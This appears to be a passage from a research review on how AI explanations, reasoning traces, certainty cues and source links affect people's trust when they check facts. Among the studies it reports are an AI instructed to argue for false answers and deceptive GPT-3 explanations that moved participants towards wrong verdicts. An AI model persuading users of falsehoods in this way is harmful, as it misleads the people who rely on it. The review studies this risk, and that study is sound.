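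Some errors were much easier to expose than others. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day 10 size. The answer is day 9, and when the AI had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, it never gave up, whichever answer it was defending.

Participants' confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, though, since they were wrong 45% of the time when they were at least 90% confident in their first answer. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade. Those who said they tend to think hard about things were somewhat harder to persuade, which suggests that being willing to work through an argument helps somewhat.

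These results may not apply to ordinary mistakes, because an AI told to defend a falsehood might argue more or less convincingly than one that has simply made an error. Unlike Palod and colleagues, Jones and colleagues also didn't pay participants for correct answers, so their participants had less reason to resist the AI's arguments.

### How often users question an answer

Outside the laboratory, people don't have to judge each answer as study participants do. In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 368,644 answers contained a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a relevant reply from the user. Users visibly questioned 28.7% of these answers, either by asking for support ("Are you sure?") or by disputing them.

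That figure could underestimate how often people check, because it misses silent checks. It could also overestimate it, because it leaves out every answer that received no reply, including the last one in each conversation, after which many users may have left satisfied. The conversations came from people who had published them or agreed to their release, and may not be typical.

How often users questioned answers also varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Questioning was more common in conversations that began with a request for technical help or information than in those that began with a writing task.

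Users often had little to check an answer against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A user who asks the chatbot for confirmation gets more text from the system that made the claim. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants asked probing questions in half of the conversations, but the AI was still highly persuasive.

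Biswas and Lin also looked at answers that came with a reasoning trace, but the results conflict. Users who questioned such answers leaned towards disputing them in one collection and towards asking for support in the other. The cause of the reversal is unknown because the two collections cover different chatbots and users, and nobody assigned the traces at random. Biswas and Lin also did not determine which answers were correct, so a user who disputed an answer may have caught an error or rejected a correct answer.

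## In fact-checking, which features of a shown rationale change trust and decisions?

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking a simple fact with a chatbot were less willing to accept its answer when the rationale contained an error or ended with a single sentence of doubt. When the rationale appeared had no clear effect. The chatbot's answers were probably all correct, so the experiment can't show whether either feature keeps people from accepting wrong ones.

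### Six questions, one of them about Miami

Sun and colleagues recruited 68 English speakers through Prolific and gave each six yes-or-no questions from a public dataset that avoided niche topics. Participants typed in each question, read the chatbot's answer and rationale, and accepted or rejected the answer. They rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 7, and their trust in the answer and in the system from 1 to 5.

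One question printed in the paper asks whether Miami is a city on the American West Coast. The chatbot answers no. The correct rationale places Miami in Florida, on the Atlantic, and defines the West Coast as the states along the Pacific. The flawed rationale first places Miami in California, but then puts it on the Atlantic and reaches the same conclusion.

Each participant saw three correct and three flawed rationales. In each set of three, one rationale ended with a cue expressing certainty (such as "I am confident in my reasoning"), one with a cue expressing uncertainty (such as "I am not fully sure about my thinking process"), and one with no cue. Some participants saw the rationale together with the answer, others saw it after a short delay that depended on its length, and others had to press a button to see it.

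| | Accepted the answer | Confidence in decision (1–7) | Trust in answer (1–5) | Trust in system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 94% | 5.77 | 4.09 | 3.87 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 5.47 | 3.81 | 3.64 |
| Certain cue | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 | 3.95 |
| No cue | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 | 3.76 |
| Uncertain cue | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 | 3.55 |
| Shown at once | 89% | 5.66 | 3.92 | 3.70 |
| Shown after a delay | 95% | 5.60 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
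| Shown on demand | 88% | 5.59 | 4.03 | 3.74 |

Both the correctness of the rationale (p = .009) and the certainty cue (p = .007) affected trust in the answer. The uncertain cue lowered this trust compared with the certain cue or no cue. The certain cue raised trust in the system and confidence in the decision compared with no cue, but Sun and colleagues don't report that it reliably raised trust in the answer.

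These figures can't show whether having a rationale raises trust compared with having none, because every participant either saw one or could open one. The paper's discussion still claims that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but the experiment didn't test that comparison. Other fact-checking experiments, such as *Show me the evidence* (2026), include a group without explanations.

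### How participants described using the rationales

At the end, participants answered two open questions: how seeing the AI's "thinking process" had affected their trust and decisions, and which features of the reasoning had helped most. Sun and colleagues found four themes in the replies:

- Participants checked the logic to decide how far to trust the answer, especially when they knew little about the topic.
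- Reasoning that they could follow increased their trust, and reasoning that contained errors or didn't fit the answer reduced it. One participant became "more wary" because the answer seemed right while the reasoning pointed elsewhere.
- They wanted separate steps, so that they could find the point where the reasoning went wrong.
- They valued statements of uncertainty, visible self-correction, and control over how much detail they saw.

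The first two themes support the hopeful view that people check the reasoning. But Sun and colleagues don't report how many participants raised each theme, and they assumed in the first question that the reasoning had affected people. The replies are better evidence of what people want from a rationale than of how carefully they read one.

### Flawed reasoning, correct answer

The lower acceptance with flawed rationales was probably a rise in underreliance. Sun and colleagues describe two rationales for each question but only one answer, and in the Miami example that answer is correct under both. They don't print the other five items, so readers can't confirm that this holds for all six. If it does, participants rejected 6% of correct answers when the rationale was sound and 14% when it was flawed, and someone who accepted every answer without reading would have made no mistakes.

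If every answer was correct, the experiment couldn't measure overreliance. The acceptance rates in the fact-checking experiment don't measure the chatbot's influence either, because Sun and colleagues didn't record what people believed beforehand. Most participants probably knew roughly where Miami is and would have answered "no" without help.

Readers don't need to know geography to spot the Miami error, because the rationale contradicts itself. In a preliminary study with ChatGPT, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed that people take inconsistencies within an explanation as a sign that it is unreliable. A rationale that consistently placed Miami in California and concluded that it was on the West Coast would be a harder test. Many readers would catch that error too, but they would need to know where Miami is.

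Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, paired flawed reasoning with both right and wrong conclusions, although their questions were moral rather than factual. They recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid tasks. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, then an AI model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the consensus of the people who labelled the dataset.

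The researchers left some of the reasoning unchanged. In the rest, they removed a step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants first reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Unaltered | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
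| Correct | Step missing | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Correct | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Correct | Invented detail | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Incorrect | Unaltered | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Incorrect | Step missing | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Incorrect | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Incorrect | Invented detail | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

Flawed reasoning lowered agreement with correct verdicts by 0.7 to 1.2 points, which fits the fall in acceptance that Sun and colleagues found. Flaws made much less difference when the verdict was incorrect, as most people seem to have disagreed with it anyway. The verdict itself mattered most, since with unaltered reasoning, agreement was 3.3 points lower for incorrect verdicts than for correct ones.

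Flaws in the reasoning therefore reduced support for correct verdicts more than for incorrect ones. Checking the reasoning may still be useful in fact-checking. Participants had moral views of their own and could reject a bad verdict without studying the argument for it, whereas someone checking an unfamiliar fact may have little else to go on.

People noticed missing steps least often. Averaged over both kinds of verdict, they reported an error in 39% of cases with a missing step, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to examine unaltered reasoning from six AI models. The Miami rationale, which contains a plainly false statement, may therefore make checking look easier than it usually is.

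### One sentence about certainty

In the fact-checking experiment, replacing a sentence expressing certainty with one expressing doubt lowered acceptance by 12 percentage points, while an error in the reasoning lowered it by 8. The replacement also changed confidence and both kinds of trust more than the error did. Compared with having neither sentence, the expression of certainty raised acceptance by 5 points and the expression of doubt lowered it by 7, so adding doubt had about the same effect on acceptance as an error.

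The experiment is too small to rank the two effects more precisely. Judging from the percentages, participants rejected only about 40 answers in 408 trials. Treating each trial as independent gives rough 95% intervals of 5 to 19 points for swapping the cues and 2 to 14 points for the error. The ranking would also depend on the error chosen, since one that the rationale corrects in the next sentence may do relatively little damage.

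One participant wrote that explicit uncertainty statements "allowed me to see how much I could trust the AI". But in this experiment the cues were unrelated to reliability, because Sun and colleagues attached each kind equally often to correct and flawed rationales. If every answer was correct, the uncertain cue led people to reject more correct answers. Responding to such a cue is still reasonable for someone who doesn't know it is arbitrary, since a sincere expression of doubt would be informative.

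Sun and colleagues warn that strong certainty combined with weak reasoning can mislead people. That is plausible, but they report average results for each cue and each kind of rationale, not for the combinations, so the results don't show whether a cue expressing certainty makes people overlook an error.

Certainty phrases can have a much larger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The range in the fact-checking experiment was narrower, from 84% to 96%, possibly because participants could judge many of the answers themselves.

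The moral-judgment experiment by Park and colleagues complicates this, because tone hardly affected agreement or trust. They used words like "might" and "perhaps" throughout the reasoning for a hedged tone, and "definitely" and "clear" for a confident one. But participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with the hedged tone, 47.0% with the neutral tone and 40.5% with the confident tone. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny.

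These percentages seem to include the unaltered reasoning, where a reported error is a false alarm, because their average of about 46% is close to the 48% for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. A confident tone may therefore make people less inclined to report any error, rather than worse at finding real ones. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that false alarms don't fully explain it.

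The two experiments also differed in ways that could explain why only one found an effect on trust. Sun and colleagues used an explicit statement about certainty and showed each participant all three versions, which made the contrast easy to notice. Park and colleagues showed each participant a single tone, which is closer to the experience of a user whose chatbot always sounds equally sure.

### Certainty cues that come from the model

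A cue that reflects the model's actual uncertainty could help people decide which answers to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three such cues with 192 people answering difficult medical questions. Each participant saw eight AI answers with reasoning, four correct and four incorrect, and could follow links or search the web before deciding.

One group saw no uncertainty information. A second group saw a bar showing the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with an uncertainty score for each. A fourth saw words marked in red, with darker red for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. A low probability doesn't necessarily mean that a word is factually doubtful, because a model can also assign one when several other wordings would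 work.

| Uncertainty shown for | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the cues improved decisions. Marking individual words raised acceptance of correct and wrong answers by about six points each, so people agreed with the AI more but were no better at telling when it was right. The score for the whole answer seems to have made them worse at telling, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant. The model's estimates may have contributed, since Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident.

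Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step also reduced checking. Participants who saw this information clicked links less often than the group without it (0.32 per question compared with 0.56) and made fewer web searches (0.25 compared with 0.34). They checked less even though they were less confident in their own answers (3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25). One of them skipped verification because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. No group saw the diagram without the uncertainty scores, so the diagram may have caused these differences instead.

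Wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Sun and colleagues wrote all their cues in the first person, which may have strengthened the effect.

### At once, after a delay or on demand

The evidence that timing makes no difference is weak. Each participant in the fact-checking experiment saw only one format, so each group had just 22 or 23 people if participants were split evenly. Average trust in the answer was almost identical whether the rationale appeared at once or after a delay, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.4 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as that of swapping the certainty cues. Acceptance was 7 points higher with the delay than on demand, with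 an interval from about −2 to 16.

Sun and colleagues calculated that 48 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is plausible for the certainty cues, because each participant saw all of them, but not for the format. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* that they needed 211 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the same nominal size, because each of their participants would experience only one version. The fact-checking experiment is more precise than this comparison suggests because it averaged six answers per person, but that doesn't make up for such small groups.

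Tan and colleagues tested delays before a chatbot's whole answer, without showing a rationale. Their 240 participants used the chatbot for writing or advice tasks, and its replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People rated the replies as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than after 2 seconds (5.76), and as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Trust didn't differ reliably between the delays. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

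In *Watching AI Think* (2026), the experiment with the five-second thinking panels, people interpreted the pause differently depending on the text they saw. Those who saw emotionally supportive sentences felt that the chatbot was pausing to understand their needs, while those who saw promises of expertise described a more mechanical effort to produce a good suggestion. A delayed rationale could have a similar effect in fact-checking, but the experiment by Sun and colleagues was too small to detect a modest effect.

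Showing the rationale on demand might matter most for people who never open it. Sun and colleagues don't report how many participants pressed the button, so the on-demand group mixes people who read the rationale with people who saw only the answer, in unknown proportions. The button also showed either the whole rationale or none of it, whereas several participants had asked for a summary they could expand.

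Timing can also give people a chance to think before the AI influences them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which people had to wait for the AI's recommendation or commit to their own judgment before seeing it. These measures reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations did, although three such measures failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Sun and colleagues didn't test this use of timing, because none of their three formats required participants to commit to an answer before seeing the chatbot's.

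## Do people check facts better with an AI explanation than with a bare verdict or the evidence?

When people can read the evidence behind an AI system's verdict, adding an explanation makes little measurable difference to how well they judge it. When they can't, an explanation leads them to accept more right answers and probably more wrong ones too. Source texts, and even links to them, help people reject wrong answers more than explanations do.

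The experiments behind these conclusions used short arguments for a verdict, not reasoning traces, so they apply most directly to the justification a chatbot includes in its reply.

### Verdicts with the evidence beside them

In *Show me the evidence*, researchers at the University of Copenhagen showed 208 people on Prolific an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The system, a medium-sized open-weight model (Qwen2.5-14B), labelled this false with 31% certainty. Participants could click on two boxes to read the documents it had used.

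The three groups differed only in the text that came with the verdict:

- The no-explanation group (69 people) read a sentence that restated the verdict and the certainty.
- The verdict group (69) read reasons for the verdict. For the windmill claim, the text quoted a passage saying that a turbine on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less.
- The uncertainty group (70) read which passages in the documents agreed or conflicted, and how this raised or lowered the system's certainty.

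The system was right about half of the claims. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research".

| Text with the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference (points) | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
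| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

In every group, participants used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones. The kind of text had no significant effect on how often they used the AI's verdict (p = .164) or on how well they told correct verdicts from incorrect ones (p = .909). The researchers conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence.

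The data still don't rule out a moderate increase in reliance on wrong verdicts. People who read reasons for the verdict followed wrong verdicts 4 percentage points more often than the no-explanation group. A rough 95% interval, which treats every judgment as independent, runs from a decrease of 4 points to an increase of 12.

These figures measure reliance, which corresponds only loosely to accuracy. If using a right verdict and declining a wrong one both count as good choices, the three groups chose well 69%, 68% and 70% of the time. But "Do more research" is not a judgment that a claim is true or false, so someone who chose it every time would avoid all overreliance without checking anything.

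The researchers first asked for a plain true-or-false judgment. In a trial, three people thought aloud as they worked, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. People may have little use for either a verdict or an explanation when they have the evidence and no time limit.

### What people did with the documents

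Participants could name more than one influence on each decision, and they named the evidence 68% of the time, the AI's explanation 52% and their own knowledge 20%. All but three of the 208 opened at least one document. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. Opening a box on the same screen takes less effort than following a link, and participants in this study also knew it was about fact-checking.

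Participants who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the documents, yet they judged the verdicts about as well as those who saw none. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. They also gave participants something to compare with the documents. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

The experiment can't show that the evidence documents prevented overreliance, because all the groups had them. Testing that would require another group with an explanation but no documents. Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers, acknowledges this problem in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and suggests that the documents may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations.

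Evidence can mislead people too. The researchers left out source names so that familiar ones wouldn't sway participants, and told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Many still tried to judge the quality of the sources, and some took statistics as a good sign, so a document with invented figures might have seemed reliable to them.

Trust ratings were nearly the same with and without explanations, at 32 to 34 on a scale from 10 to 50. People who trusted the system more followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of .43) and used the evidence less (−.29). Participants rated their trust at the end, so they may have used the evidence because they distrusted the system, or they may have trusted it less after finding errors while using the evidence.

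The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the AI within each group. These contradict the positive overall correlation, because the groups barely differed in average trust. The three group figures average −.29, so they are probably correlations between trust and evidence use instead.

### ChatGPT's explanations against Wikipedia

Explanations looked much less helpful in an older experiment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

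Each of the five groups had 16 people. The first had no help, and the second read ten paragraphs that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia. The third read a verdict and short explanation from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The fourth read ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and the fifth read both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the explanation.

The table gives the share of claims people judged correctly. It sorts the claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict, even for groups that never saw that explanation.

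| Help with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people judged 74% correctly with the explanation, 73% with the paragraphs and 59% without help. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs.

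When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did 19 points worse than those who read the paragraphs. The rough 95% interval for this gap, calculated from the published standard deviations, is 2 to 36 points. Those who read the explanation also did 14 points worse than people with no help, but the evidence for this second gap is weaker because its interval runs from 31 points worse to 3 points better.

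Whether the explanation or the paragraphs help people more on average depends on the AI's accuracy. If ChatGPT is right with probability *p*, and people's accuracy stays as in the table, replacing the paragraphs with the explanation changes the share of correct judgments by 0.08*p* − 0.19(1 − *p*). This is an improvement when *p* is above about 70%. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims in the experiment, and a current model would probably do better. On average, people could then judge more claims correctly with the explanation than with the paragraphs, while still accepting most of the AI's mistakes.

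None of the groups saw a verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone might have been enough to persuade the readers who accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers. Their written reasons suggest that both the verdict and the explanation mattered. Some found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, and others knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT.

The same gap affects the result for two-sided arguments, which Si and colleagues tested as a way to reduce overreliance. These arguments raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Unlike the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, these arguments came without the AI's own verdict, so readers could not rely on it too much. Readers also had to decide between two arguments that might both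 sound good. For example, ChatGPT's argument for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins simply stated that he did, although he ranked fifth.

### Errors people caught and errors they made

The written reasons also show how people resisted wrong explanations. When people saw only a wrong explanation and still judged the claim correctly, 41% of their reasons mentioned that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was taken to New York for burial, but its explanation described both events.

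When people also had the Wikipedia paragraphs, 64% of the reasons for resisting a wrong explanation cited the paragraphs, and only 16% mentioned a contradiction. Source texts thus let people catch errors even in consistent explanations. But people sometimes misread the texts, which was the most common reason (38%) this group rejected a correct explanation.

People who didn't see the paragraphs most often rejected correct explanations because of personal knowledge or a guess (46%). One participant overruled ChatGPT's correct explanation about a music room at Alcatraz because they misremembered something from a tour of the prison.

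On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people were 35% accurate with the explanation alone and 43% accurate with the paragraphs added, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .15). But the paper's introduction lists this combination among the methods that significantly reduced overreliance. People who saw both spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs, but they did no better on these claims than people who saw only the paragraphs.

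### Why the two experiments disagree

Readers of ChatGPT's explanations accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts, while no group in the Copenhagen experiment used more than 39% of the wrong ones. Several differences between the two studies' designs could explain the gap.

One difference is that every group in the Copenhagen experiment saw the AI's verdict, so comparing the groups measures what the explanation adds. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the verdict came only with the explanation, so the comparison measures the effect of both together.

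The evidence also differed. Copenhagen participants had two documents per claim, and the researchers had edited the explanations to refer clearly to them. Si's participants had ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each, but for nearly a fifth of the claims these lacked information needed to reach a verdict. The claims in Si's study were also harder because their writers had tried to fool people.

The choices participants were given may matter most. Copenhagen participants could ask for more research if they had doubts, but Si's participants had to choose between true and false. Even when Si's participants saw the paragraphs beside the explanation, the closest match to the Copenhagen design, they accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts, so access to evidence can't explain the whole gap. Nobody has yet varied the choices while keeping the claims and the evidence the same.

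### Explanations and links tested separately

A larger experiment includes the bare answers that Si and colleagues left out. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the answer is no).

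A fictional AI called Theta answered eight questions, four correctly and four incorrectly. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and every participant saw all four combinations. GPT-4o wrote the explanations post hoc, after the researchers had told it which answer to defend. The links led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages. Participants could follow the links but were not supposed to search the web.

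| With the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones. This happened because the questions chosen were ones that most people first guessed wrong, so Theta's mistakes looked plausible and its correct answers looked odd.

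Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Reliance on right answers rose by 11 points, clearly more than chance would explain. Reliance on wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, but this increase is less certain, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to 11. The increase may have been larger for right answers because they were surprising and readers needed a reason to believe them. On questions where people's first guess is usually right, the increase might be larger for wrong answers.

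Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. No other addition reduced overreliance, and participants' decisions were better than chance only when they had links.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked in every case where they could. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may both click more and judge better, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference.

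Explanations also made people feel less need to check. When Theta gave a bare wrong answer, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. When it explained the wrong answer, only 28% did, and confidence in the final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Links raised confidence in wrong answers by nearly as much, but 47% of participants still wanted to ask a follow-up question.

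### What an explanation adds to the evidence

In the table from Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to an answer that already had links raised acceptance by 6.5 points for right answers and by 8.7 points for wrong ones, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 16 points for the wrong ones. The explanation seems to have undone most of the protection the links gave.

This fits the Copenhagen results better than the papers' conclusions suggest. In Copenhagen, giving reasons for the verdict raised the use of right verdicts by 3 points and of wrong ones by 4. The interval for the wrong ones, from −4 to 12, easily includes the increase that Kim and colleagues found. In Si and colleagues' experiment, adding ChatGPT's explanation and verdict to the Wikipedia paragraphs raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 11 when ChatGPT was wrong.

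In all three experiments, an explanation that argued for the AI's answer made people who already had evidence accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The effect on wrong answers is clearly above chance only in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the other two experiments are too small to rule out such an effect. However, readers of the Copenhagen text about uncertainty, which also described conflicts in the evidence, used 3 points fewer wrong verdicts than the no-explanation group, a difference that could easily be chance.

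### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that GPT-4o wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = .002).

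This only partly supports the hopeful view that people read explanations critically. Seven in ten accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, and acceptance of wrong answers without any explanation was only slightly higher, at about 73%. The contradictions also arose by accident in three questions. People may have found those wrong answers less plausible to begin with, in which case the contradictions would not fully explain the lower acceptance.

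In the Miami example from Sun and colleagues' fact-checking study, a contradiction led people to reject a correct answer. Kim and colleagues' study included no contradictory explanations for correct answers, so its results can't show whether people who notice contradictions become better judges or just more sceptical.

### When an AI checks the news

People's existing political views about claims further complicate fact-checking on social media. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. They saw the headlines alone, with a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, with a button that revealed this fact-check, or with a fact-check written by people.

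ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labelling three as true and four as false, and giving uncertain verdicts on the other 13.

The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Compared with headlines alone, ChatGPT's fact-checks changed discernment by −4.5 points, with an interval from −10 to 1. The human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

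The effect depended on ChatGPT's verdict. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it gave an uncertain verdict, perhaps because people took the uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. Correct verdicts did not reliably change belief in true or false headlines, although people became 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled true.

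The human fact-checks had an advantage mainly because they raised belief in true headlines, for which ChatGPT usually gave no verdict. Like ChatGPT's, they did little to reduce belief in false ones. A current system that searches the web would probably give a verdict more often. Participants also knew when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, while the group that saw human fact-checks did not learn who had written them. The result therefore doesn't prove that people learn more from human explanations than from an AI's.

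People who chose to press a button to read ChatGPT's fact-checks believed false headlines 29 points more often than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headlines false. DeVerna and colleagues point out that this comparison can't establish a cause, because they didn't assign participants to press the button. People may ask for a fact-check mainly when a headline already seems plausible to them.

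### Explanations written to mislead

DeVerna and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared verdicts with and without explanations in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw the AI's response and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason. About half of the responses were deceptive, calling a true statement false or a false one true.

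The researchers made the explanations by having GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because...". They generated several for each statement and kept the best. One false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the headline was true and described a nationwide bus tour for abortion rights. Even if the tour were real, that wouldn't show that the event existed.

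Danry and colleagues found that a deceptive explanation shifted beliefs towards the wrong verdict more than the wrong verdict alone did. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. This may be partly because people already leaned towards the truth, which would leave honest explanations less room to move their ratings.

Explanations were less persuasive when their reasons didn't support their verdict, which matches the effect of contradictions in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Neither a tendency to think twice before answering nor low trust in AI necessarily protected people.

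One of the printed examples casts doubt on the trivia part of the experiment. It treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by the "deceptive" explanation would have learned something correct. The later version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers only the 589 people who rated news headlines and reports the same main findings.

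The researchers had filtered out the weak explanations, so ordinary wrong ones may be less persuasive than those they tested. But their experiment included a comparison with a bare verdict, which the experiment by Si and colleagues lacked, and the results suggest that a wrong explanation can add to the harm done by a wrong verdict.

### The effects by study

The numbers below are percentage-point changes in the share of correct decisions. In the Copenhagen experiment, a decision is correct if the person uses a right verdict or declines a wrong one. For headlines, it is correct if the person believes a true headline or disbelieves a false one.

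| Study | Task | Comparison | Effect when the AI is right | Effect when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Show me the evidence* | Use an AI verdict or do more research | Reasons for the verdict added to verdict and evidence | +3.3 | −4.0 |
| Si and colleagues | Judge difficult claims true or false | Explained verdict instead of Wikipedia paragraphs | +8 | −19 |
| Si and colleagues | Same | Explained verdict added to Wikipedia paragraphs | +8 | −11 |
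| Kim and colleagues | Answer difficult factual questions | Explanation added to a bare answer | +11.0 | −4.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | Same | Links added to a bare answer | +6.2 | +10.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Same | Explanation added to an answer with links | +6.5 | −8.7 |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Decide whether to believe political headlines | ChatGPT's fact-check added to the headline | No reliable change | −12.8 (true headlines called false) |
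| Danry and colleagues | Rate the truth of headlines | Explained verdict instead of a bare one | Explanations less persuasive than when the AI is wrong | Larger shift towards the wrong verdict |

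## Does visible reasoning lead people to set aside what only they know?

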